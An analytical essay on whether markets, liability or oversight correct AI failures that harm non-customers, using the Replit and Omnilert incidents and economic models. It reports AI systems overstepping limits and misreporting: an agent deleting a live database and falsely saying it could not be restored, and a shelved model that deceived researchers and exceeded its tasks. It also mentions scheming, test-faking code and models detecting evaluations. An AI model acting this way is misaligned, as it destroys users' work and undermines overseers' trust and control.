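# Whether markets correct AI failures that harm people who are not customers

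## How a failure costs a developer money, and whose failures do not

Market discipline is pressure from customers, investors and rivals on a company to fix a failing product, without a court or regulator. It works mainly through sales. When a product disappoints buyers, they leave or complain, and the company fixes it to keep their money. But many AI products affect people who never bought them. Here, a customer is a person or body that pays the developer or vendor and can stop paying. A non-customer is anyone harmed by a product who does not pay its developer.

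Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nothing in the code is supposed to change. It also wrongly told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the deletion back; according to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data by hand. Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to SFist (2025), he offered a refund and said that staff had worked through the weekend to start separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

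Omnilert sells software that searches school camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged a bag of crisps held by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Security staff cancelled the alert, but police came anyway. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a complaint since filed by Allen and three other students, which alleges that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered the teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. Omnilert expressed regret and told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", according to a CNN report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The school district, which pays for the software under a three-year, $2.6 million contract, took the same view of the technology, according to The Baltimore Banner. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos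 Mix-Up* (2026) reported that the district still supported the system a year later.

Two anecdotes are weak evidence, and these two differ in more than who paid. The district's contract runs until 2027, so the district has not yet had to decide whether to renew. Some of the blame at Kenwood may also belong to the people who acted on a cancelled alert. Still, both failures were public within days, and nobody doubted which product was involved. Replit had upset the person who paid it, while Omnilert had not, and the pressure on Omnilert now comes from a court. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that the students' suit of 17 November 2026 names the company as well as the schools and the county.

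### Exit, voice and the people who have neither

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that people can react to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving it, which he called exit, or by complaining to it, which he called voice. Lemkin used voice, and could also have used exit. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested Hirschman's idea on tweets to the major US airlines and found that people tweeted at an airline more when its service got worse. In their model, voice is part of a continuing relationship between firm and customer, and a firm listens because the person complaining may buy again. Allen can complain, but he has no purchase to withhold from Omnilert. His best hope of influence through the market is that he, his parents or the local voters might persuade the district to use its own exit or voice.

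What happened to him fits the definition of an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on someone who is not party to it. Pigou described the structure in *The Economics of Welfare* without using the word. In his account, A is paid to serve B and, in doing so, harms other people who cannot enforce compensation. His cases include a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits over the neighbour's land, and factory smoke that dirties a whole town's washing. Here A is Omnilert, B is the school district, and the students are the other people harmed.

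An externality does not require a malfunction. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count among AI's externalities the higher electricity bills of households near data centres, which can occur while every machine inside runs perfectly. Failures are the narrower class, and they can fall on three kinds of people whom sales revenue represents badly:

- Third parties are bystanders, such as Allen, and people about whom a system makes a decision, such as a job applicant whom a screening model rejects.
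- Thinly represented groups are users too few, or too sparse in the data, for their losses to affect a developer's revenue much. Speakers of a small language who use a speech recogniser are an example. Many of them are customers in the full sense and have both exit and voice; there just aren't many of them.
- Future people cannot pay for anything yet. Faivre and Cen note that part of the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI falls on later generations, while private firms collect the gains now.

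### From harm to repair

Several things must happen in order before a failure costs a developer enough in sales to prompt a repair. Someone must notice the harm, and someone must trace it to the product. Whoever pays for the product must then leave, demand a lower price or complain in a way that makes leaving plausible. The developer must lose revenue or expect to, and must find a fix that costs less than the income it would save. Developers also repair failures out of conscience, professional pride or fear of a lawsuit, but those motives are separate from lost sales.

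A failure that harms third parties may cost the developer nothing because nobody notices it. A rejected applicant sees the rejection but not the model behind it. Faivre and Cen say that the individual harms of discrimination are hard to observe and hard to link to a particular system, and that a loss of privacy often stays hidden until someone misuses the data. Developers may not know about the problem either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, say that evidence about the risks of general-purpose AI is slow to emerge. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release can miss a dangerous capability.

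At Kenwood, however, people easily noticed the failure and traced it to the detector, but the payer had limited reason to penalize the developer. The district had bought a detector that sends doubtful images to people for checking, so a false alarm that a person then cancels is within the product's specification. The district did suffer some of the harm, through bad press and now litigation, but someone else was handcuffed.

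A group with few members among a product's users faces a different problem. Its members use the product themselves, so they notice when it fails. The failures are somewhat harder to trace, since a handful of odd reports can look like user error. Members may react as strongly as other customers, and the developer may still do nothing because the whole group's business is worth less than the fix would cost. How often this happens depends on the size of the group.

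A failure that harms future people has few ways to cost the developer money. The harm comes after the sale, when the company may have closed, and the people who pay the developer today lose nothing from it. An owner who cares what the firm will be worth in forty years has some reason to act, but discounting, which values later money less than money now, weakens that reason.

The first four steps fit in a formula:

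expected loss per failure = P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(payer reacts) × margin lost

Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened, so P(traced) is the chance that somebody traces a harm that somebody has already noticed. The margin is the revenue the developer loses when a payer reacts, minus what it would have spent serving that payer. A fix saves the developer money only if it costs less than the formula's result multiplied by the number of failures.

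Suppose a product fails 1,000 times a year, each failure does $10,000 of harm, and a fix costs $2 million. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

| | Failures that hit customers | Failures that hit non-customers |
|---|---|---|
| P(noticed) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| P(traced) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| P(payer reacts) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Margin lost when a payer reacts | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss per failure | $3,360 | $54 |
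| Expected loss per year | $3.36 million | $54,000 |
| Does a $2 million fix pay? | Yes | No |

The harm is $10 million a year in both columns, so the fix is worth five times its price to society in each. The developer buys it only in the left-hand column. Even if the fix were permanent, the developer's savings from preventing harm to non-customers would take about 37 years to cover its price, before counting interest.

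The formula does not include the $10,000 of harm. If each failure did $100,000 of harm instead, the developer's expected loss on a non-customer would still be $54, unless the greater harm were also easier to notice or more shocking to the payer. Customers aren't fully protected either, because the developer would decline a $5 million fix that would prevent $10 million of harm to them.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what publicity can do. If people noticed every harm to a non-customer and traced it correctly, the expected loss would rise from $54 to $600 per failure, or $600,000 a year, which is still well short of $2 million. Buyers' indifference is the larger obstacle. If people noticed and traced these harms as often as they do harms to customers, the fix would start to pay for itself once buyers reacted to about 12% of traced failures, rather than the assumed 2%. The result therefore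 depends heavily on how much buyers care about harm to outsiders, which is an empirical question.

The formula may understate the market's ability to correct failures because it treats them as separate events, each influencing at most one payer. A scandal can influence many payers at once, so a developer that fears one may spend more on prevention than the average failure would justify.

### Pigou's charge and Coase's bargain

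Pigou saw that the two parties to a contract cannot fix this sort of harm by rewriting the contract, because it falls on somebody outside it. He proposed that the state impose "extraordinary restraints", most obviously taxes. Economists now describe the ideal version as a charge equal to the harm. In the example, the developer would owe $10,000 per failure, or $10 million a year, so it would buy the $2 million fix. Any charge above about $2,000 per failure would have the same effect. Accuracy matters more when a fix costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents, because too high a charge could then lead the developer to make repairs that aren't worth making, or drive a useful product off the market.

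A charge still depends on someone noticing each failure and tracing it. A tax authority that spots failures no better than the public does in the right-hand column would catch 9% of them. A charge of $10,000 on each one caught would then average $900 per failure, and the fix would again cost the developer more than it saved. To restore the full incentive, the authority would have to charge roughly $111,000 for each failure it caught, and it would also have to know the monetary value of the harm. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI for several purposes, concede that this value is often hard to estimate, and they think that harms to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for a tax.

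In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that Pigou's followers had framed the matter wrongly. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting B from A inflicts a loss on A. A gun detector tuned to raise fewer false alarms may miss more guns, and somebody bears that loss too. Coase thought the useful question was which arrangement produces the most value overall, and that the parties could often find it by bargaining.

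Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crop. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give the steer up, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, and the herd ends up the same size. The modern statement of this result, known as the Coase theorem, is that resources end up in efficient use whoever held the rights at the start, if people are rational and transacting costs nothing (Medema 2020). Medema adds further conditions for the outcome to be the same whoever held the rights, including that people's wealth does not limit how they express what things are worth to them, which is a demanding condition when the victims are poor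 and the developer is not.

Coase himself called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption". To strike a bargain, people must find out whom to deal with, tell them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A farmer and his neighbour can manage that. Suppose instead that the 1,000 invented failures strike at random among a million people. Each person faces an expected harm of $10 a year, and a share of the fix would cost each of them $2. Each would gain $8 from the deal, but finding, informing and signing up a million scattered strangers would cost more than $8 a head. Each would also do better to let the others pay, since the fix protects even those who contribute nothing. No one can bargain with future people, because they do not exist yet.

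Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help when many people are involved, as with smoke pollution. He also warned that regulators are fallible, answer to political pressure and face no competition, and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest course. He wrote that deciding where to draw the line required detailed study of how each arrangement works in practice.

There are three competing positions on how to correct AI failures that harm people who are not customers. The first is that markets suffice, because customers, investors and rivals care enough about harm to outsiders, or about the scandal it causes, to make developers repair it. The second is to rely on liability and insurance, which make the developer or its insurer pay after the harm. These deter less when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The third is oversight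 before harm occurs, by a body that can compel tests, audits or changes even if no customer has complained and no victim has sued.

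## The case that markets will correct AI failures

Defenders of this position argue that a developer has to make its systems safe to keep selling them, and that systems safe for their buyers will mostly be safe for everyone else, though few defenders think competition fixes everything. Economists developed the first part of this argument long before there was an AI industry.

### Why a firm would keep its promises

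Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would stop a firm from cheating its customers if no court could enforce a contract. They assumed that managers care only about money and that buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it, except to check that it meets some minimum quality. Such a firm can charge the price of a good product and deliver a poor one only once, because buyers in the model tell each other everything at no cost and all avoid the firm in the next round of purchases.

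The threat of losing customers turns out not to be enough. Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns no extra profit and gives up nothing by cheating. It stays honest only if the price is higher than that. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money", which buyers pay so that the firm has future profits worth protecting. Write H for the profit from one round of honest sales, C for the profit from one round of cheating, and r for the interest rate between rounds. The honest firm earns H again and again, the cheat earns C once, and honesty pays if

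C / H < (1 + r) / r

At an interest rate of 5% the right-hand side is 21, so cheating is worthwhile only if one round of it brings in more than 21 times the profit of an honest round. This gives the seller a powerful incentive to be honest. But r covers the time between purchases, which may be longer than a year. If customers buy every three years and the annual interest rate is still 5%, r is about 16% and the multiple falls to about 7, because a cheating seller collects three years of profit before anyone can leave. Long contracts, like the Baltimore County school district's three-year deal with Omnilert, weaken the incentive in this way.

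High profits attract new firms, which would normally push the price down. They can't do that here because buyers treat a low price as a sign of low quality, so firms spend the price premium on things that are worthless to anyone else, such as advertising, a logo or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like a bond because a firm that cheats loses the value of what it bought.

The mechanism fails if everyone knows when the firm will stop selling. The firm will cheat in its last round, so buyers will refuse to pay the premium in that round. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Klein and Leffler reply that buyers usually don't know the date. A developer close to insolvency may know it, though, and one that expects its next system to settle the competition for good similarly has little reason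 to care what customers do afterwards.

The model also works only if buyers know whose product failed. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell, one firm's poor quality reduces sales across the industry, and each firm has less reason to be careful. AI developers would face the same problem if people blamed one developer's scandal on "AI" in general.

In this model, quality means something the buyer gets. Klein and Leffler's examples include petrol mileage and the quietness of appliance motors. Drivers pay for their petrol, so the market corrects poor mileage, but their exhaust mostly affects other people. Appliance buyers have to live with the noise of the motor, so their demand for quiet ones benefits the neighbours too. People who expect markets to make AI safe for outsiders are assuming that most of its faults, like motor noise, also affect the customer.

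### "Put in the work, get the reward"

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Belfield (2023) argued in *If your AI model is going to sell* that safety work was in AI companies' own commercial interest. OpenAI had spent six months on safety research and testing. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contrasted this with products that companies had to withdraw and so could not earn money from. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016 after it made racist remarks. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it had invented academic papers.

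These cases are good evidence that embarrassment can kill a product quickly, even without a long record of lost sales. They are weaker evidence of lasting damage. Belfield suggests that Meta's failures probably worsened its trust problems, and cites surveys that ranked it the least trustworthy American technology company. But those surveys date from 2021, before Galactica and the other Meta failures on Belfield's list. The list also includes Meta's release of the weights of its model LLaMA, the numbers needed to run a copy. The weights spread to the message board 4chan, where Belfield expected people to use them for disinformation. The victims would be outsiders, and Belfield does not mention any customer who left Meta over the release.

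Later in March 2023, Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* made a bolder commercial argument about future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. Aschenbrenner wrote that current alignment methods depend on people checking a model's behaviour, and that people will not be able to check 100,000 lines of code they don't understand. A developer could therefore have a superhuman system and be unable to deploy it, because nobody would accept "probably not" when asking whether it might go haywire. Whoever solved alignment convincingly would be able to ship a product that others couldn't. Even if safety problems blocked deployment in only half of possible futures, the solution would still be very valuable.

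Aschenbrenner drew on the early weeks of covid, when governments that had seemed to ignore the virus suddenly imposed lockdowns. He expected a similar response to AI, with pressure from newspapers, employees, boards and the national security establishment, though he thought it would be clumsy and conceded that it might be totally ineffectual. Customers play a small part in his account. The developer loses revenue because governments and the public won't let it deploy, so its incentive to invest in safety depends largely on somebody having the power to stop deployment. Belfield also expected regulation to require safety work soon. Both arguments support investing in safety for profit, but neither shows that profit would be enough if nobody could compel developers to act.

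A more purely commercial argument is that companies lose out to competitors if they ignore their customers. Developers already tune their models to what buyers want and the law allows. If AI keeps improving step by step, with no single moment when one team builds the first AGI, this pressure has no obvious stopping point. Customers and laws would then shape how AI systems behave more than developers' private morals would. Defenders of this view admit that training frontier models is so expensive that a few firms may dominate, leaving customers with nowhere else to go.

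The same camp disputes the comparison of AI failures with pollution. A power station's carbon emissions barely affect its owner. A company that uses a misaligned AI is more like one with a dishonest bookkeeper or an engineer who takes secret shortcuts. It bears the losses first, as Replit's customer did when the AI agent deleted the customer's database, and companies already pay for audits and supervision to avoid such losses. One contributor to *ceselder's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives similar examples, including agents that leak a user's personal data or write code that fakes its test results. The contributor thinks alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling AI agents.

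Harm can also pass through a customer to the public, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 disabled airlines' computers and stranded their passengers. If most AI failures reach the public this way, outsiders can benefit, without doing anything themselves, when the firms they deal with protect their own interests. The bookkeeper comparison fits the gun detector at Kenwood High School less well, because the detector did roughly what its buyer had ordered.

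### Who invests in safety when firms compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turned the commercial argument into mathematics. One provider sells access to a large language model, and several competing firms build it into their services. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. The model makes each agency cheaper to run, but a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking will cost the agency money. The companies act in this order:

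1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

Each company looks ahead to what the others will do later, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards. A firm's cost per unit of output is

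c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the firm adds. The term a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, and b sets the size of the accident costs that more data can remove. A larger β means data helps faster. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own data. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

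Each firm has a target level of safety data and adds to what the provider has supplied until it reaches that target. The target rises with b, falls with the price of data, and depends on how much profit a firm gains by cutting its costs. Competition increases that gain, because a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from this shift, since the rivals lose the business, so the firms spend more on safety than they would if they were maximizing their joint profit.

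As an illustration, I put invented numbers into Tsoy's formulas: five firms, services halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1. The firms' target is then about 53% above the level that maximizes industry profit, but about 3% below the level that maximizes industry profit and consumers' gains together. Competition pushes the target past this higher level only when there are more firms or their services are more alike. Competition doesn't always raise safety, because it also reduces the profits that pay for data.

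The provider, by contrast, collects too little safety data. Its data helps every firm, but it negotiates with each one separately and keeps only part of the value it creates. If it has half the bargaining power, charges flat subscriptions and works with a ρ of 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding some of their own. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but the separate negotiations don't lead them to do so. While the firms are still adding data, they make up the shortfall themselves, so the final product is just as safe but costs more to make safe. The product is less safe when the amount that would be best for the provider to collect exceeds the total the firms are aiming for.

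More competition among providers might not help. In Tsoy's extension to several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. A moderate compulsory standard for the provider can raise the industry's profits while the firms are still collecting data, because it secures the shared investment that the firms failed to arrange. A strict standard may drive the provider out of the market. Both results assume perfect enforcement, which is optimistic about the regulator.

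Any protection for outsiders depends on b, the amount an accident costs the firms. Tsoy assumes this cost comes from lost reputation or regulatory penalties, so some of the "market" incentive may come from a regulator. In the basic version, the provider suffers no reputational loss and has no liability. The main welfare measure omits even the direct harm accidents do to consumers, although an appendix adds it. The model includes harm to third parties only through its effect on firms' costs.

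In another appendix, which allows for several kinds of accident, firms deal with each kind separately. A firm could then be careful about the accidents that its customers punish and careless about the rest. In the earlier invented example, buyers reacted to harm to non-customers a tenth as often as to harm to customers. If that made b a tenth as large for accidents that harm non-customers, and β were 1, the firm would aim for about a third as much safety data against those accidents. If the firm lost nothing from them, it would add no safety data against them.

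Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. That limit is reasonable for a model of travel agents, but it means the results are not evidence about the failures that worried Aschenbrenner.

### Restraint that no law compelled

OpenAI's decision to shelve its new model GPT-6.1 Astra seems to support the optimists. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it had fallen short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October,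 and people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so shelving it was a real sacrifice.

Revenue alone could explain that decision. A business that buys an agent to work unattended would be the first to suffer if it lied and overstepped its task, so the firm in Klein and Leffler's model would have held it back too. OpenAI also gave up less revenue than it may seem, because it had launched a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month and could still sell that. The decision would also fit two other motives, since staff may have believed that the release would be wrong and managers may have feared what regulators would do after an accident. It is still some evidence that markets protect customers, and outsiders would have benefited wherever the same misbehaviour could have hurt them.

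Anthropic's decision is harder to explain by sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a language model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and customers could not have complained about a model that did not yet exist. A reputation for caution might win business later, as Belfield would predict. Anthropic might also hope to influence the rules that lawmakers write, or to show that it doesn't need them. Still, the most natural explanation seems to be that Anthropic believes in the danger.

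If so, the delay depended on who was running the company, not on market discipline. The effect may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### What customers can see

Critics of the market position mostly accept that safe products sell, but they object that customers can only reward what looks safe to them. Suppose an AI system starts to do something like fraudulent bookkeeping, and its developer trains it against examples of the behaviour until the behaviour seems to stop. The system may have become honest, or it may have learned to cheat only where nobody will notice. The customer can't tell the difference, and the developer has little commercial reason to find out, since the cheap fix has already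 stopped the complaints. Critics compare this with the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription makes sense to the patient but resistance builds up for everyone.

On this account, developers will fund some safety research and neglect the rest. They have much more reason to prevent a chatbot from insulting its users than to study how models work internally or to study scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. The reply in ceselder's thread makes this point and adds that such research takes money away from making the product more engaging. Buyers may also knowingly accept some dishonesty, because a model that sometimes lies about its work but does twice as much of it can be a better purchase than an honest, weaker one.

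Defenders of markets reply that buyers have often relied on other people to judge what they can't judge themselves. Only a few specialists need to understand the evidence that a system is aligned, as long as customers trust them or a public body that employs them. Customers also don't need to suffer a betrayal before they worry about one. If researchers showed in the laboratory that powerful models carry out well-planned thefts, a bank would have a selfish reason to pay extra for a model less likely to rob it. The bank itself would benefit from the better product, unlike a buyer who shops for ethical reasons.

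This reply works well for risks to the bank, provided the tests are reliable and the seller can't fake them. If the tester is a public body with power to compel access, though, the reply relies partly on oversight. It is much less convincing for risks to people outside the bank. An expert could prove that a lending model wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty, and the bank might reasonably keep the model because losing those applicants costs less than replacing it. For this reason, some defenders of the market accept liability as a supplement.

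The position therefore rests on the empirical premise that harm to outsiders becomes harm to customers before the damage is beyond repair and while the developer still has future sales to lose. This can happen because the same fault affects both groups, because a scandal frightens buyers, or because buyers care about the victims.

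## The case for liability and insurance

Supporters of this position accept that bystanders can't put pressure on a developer by no longer buying its product, so they want courts to apply that pressure instead. If developers have to pay damages to the people they harm, they have a financial reason to prevent further failures. In September 2026, two well-known technology investors went further, arguing that new regulation is unnecessary because people can already sue AI developers.

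### The argument of September 2026

That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down, and asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss how. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI chief until March, replied that the companies could slow down without getting anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes a post in which he wrote: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

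Sacks mainly objects to an agency that must approve models before release. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues that Chinese developers would not face. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, worries more about who would write the rules. In Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he warns of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy".

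Sacks would accept some oversight, though. He called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). His dispute with his critics is therefore mostly about whether companies should need permission before releasing their AI systems.

*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) agrees with Lonsdale that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but doesn't treat this as an argument against regulation. Aviation, for example, has both liability and regulation. Marcus had the same exchange with Senator Josh Hawley in 2023, when Hawley suggested letting people sue instead of creating an agency. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. By September 2026, Hawley supported both liability and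 regulation.

Free-market think tanks prefer existing law to special rules for AI. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute has argued that lawmakers should first check whether current law already covers a harm, and should target harmful uses of AI more than the technology. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, warns that extra penalties for using AI would deter adoption and favour organisations with more resources. The venture capital firm a16z also wants to start with harmful use in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*. The choice of defendant matters a lot to victims who are not customers. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the harmful user is hard to find and unlikely to have much money, so the hospital may have nobody worth suing if the law spares the developer.

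Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), emphasize that courts can act sooner than regulators in a podcast episode titled *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (Abraham, 2026). A judge can apply existing rules about carelessness to a new machine without waiting for a legislature. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey also argued that lawsuits produce information about how products fail, which regulators can then use. This makes courts useful as an early response to AI harms, but it is a reason to have both courts and regulators.

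### How a court turns harm into a cost

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it was careless. Economists usually call a firm careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The invented product from earlier does $10 million of harm a year when it fails, so a developer that declines the $2 million fix is careless by this test. If every victim sued and won, the damages would work like Pigou's charge, and the developer would buy the fix.

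Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. If the fix cost $12 million a year, a careful developer would not buy it, and under negligence the victims would bear the $10 million in harm. Under strict liability the developer would bear it, so it would have a reason to look for a cheaper fix, raise the product's price or sell less of it. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes this as shifting risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue.

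The distinction between negligence and strict liability matters for frontier AI because few precautions are settled. Under current American law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer is generally liable only if it failed to take well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. A firm that causes harm nobody knows how to prevent may owe nothing, and it gains little in court from discovering how. Sacks's "product liability" sounds stricter than negligence, but in design cases most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is much the same test.

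Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, uses carmakers as evidence that liability works better than regulation. In 2024 BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused the rollout and returned to systems that drivers must supervise. They cited costs, but Kessler is convinced the real reason was fear of lawsuits, since a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in an eyes-off car and the driver for a crash in a supervised one. He may be right, but he is guessing at the motive. The firms had also needed a regulator's approval for the eyes-off systems, and their retreat moved the blame for crashes back to drivers. It made other road users safer only if supervised systems crash less often than eyes-off ones.

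The same question of whom to blame arises between an AI developer and the business that uses its product. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled a user who must choose between a safe activity and a risky one that may harm third parties. An AI system advises him. It is reliable with probability p, and when it is unreliable its advice is no better than a coin toss, so the advice is right with probability

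p + (1 − p) / 2

If p is 0.8, for example, the advice is right 90% of the time. The user can pay to check the AI's work, which sometimes exposes an unreliable answer. The developer can spend money to raise p, but the user can't see how much it has spent.

If the user is liable for the harm, he has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the user may stop checking because someone else will pay. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is better only when getting users to check is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough without those checks.

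At Kenwood High School, police came even though the human check worked. This supports making the school district pay for at least part of the harm. That would also put indirect pressure on the developer, because a district that pays for false alarms has a reason to bargain for fewer of them or buy another detector.

### What an insurer adds

Most firms that face large damages would like to insure against them. Unless the premium reflects the firm's precautions, insurance weakens the incentive from liability, because the insurer pays for the firm's mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the developer in the example buys full cover for its $10 million of expected damages at a premium of $11 million. If the premium is the same with or without the $2 million fix, the fix saves the developer nothing. If the fix lowers the premium to $1 million, the developer buys it.

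The insurer must therefore find out how careful the firm is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use: they make the firm pay part of each loss, adjust premiums to its risk, monitor it, refuse cover unless it follows certain practices, and reject claims after gross negligence. They may also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. If these measures reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it, Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect".

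Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Trout cites some that enforced safety codes and audited the firms they covered, and others that won business by charging too little, or encouraged firms to comply only on paper and hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that the market does little to prevent, and much less with ordinary product accidents, where customers already push for care. If he is right, insurance is most useful for protecting people who are not customers, whom market discipline protects least.

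Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear on its own. He proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal is also awkward for Sacks and Lonsdale, because an insurance mandate is a form of oversight that applies before anyone has sued, even if private inspectors carry out most of it.

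Ordinary insurers, meanwhile, have been preparing to avoid the risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time. These clauses show that insurers are wary, but because they are optional, we can't tell from them how many policies now exclude AI. Some specialists, including Munich Re and Armilla, instead sell cover for AI errors.

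When an insurer excludes AI harms from a policy, a rich developer or business that uses AI must pay for its own mistakes, so moral hazard disappears. But if the firm is poor, the victim loses the only party able to pay, the insurer, and nobody inspects the firm on the victim's behalf.

### Harms that never become damages

Liability costs a developer money only if victims can win, and many can't. A victim first has to prove what caused the harm, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Several parties may also share the blame, as the detector's maker, the school's staff and the police may at Kenwood. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that these records and the AI companies' public warnings could help show that the companies foresaw the danger. But a chief executive's warning about AI in general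 doesn't help a rejected job applicant prove that a particular model was responsible. VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to push for less candour, which would make future problems harder to notice.

Many harms are also too small to sue over. A lawyer who takes a third of the damages would earn about $3,300 from a $10,000 claim, far less than it costs to have experts examine an AI system. The lawyer would earn about $3.3 million if a thousand such victims sued together, but American courts allow a class action only if the claims have enough in common. Outsiders do have one advantage over customers, because they never accepted the developer's terms of service and so haven't agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration or to limit what they can claim.

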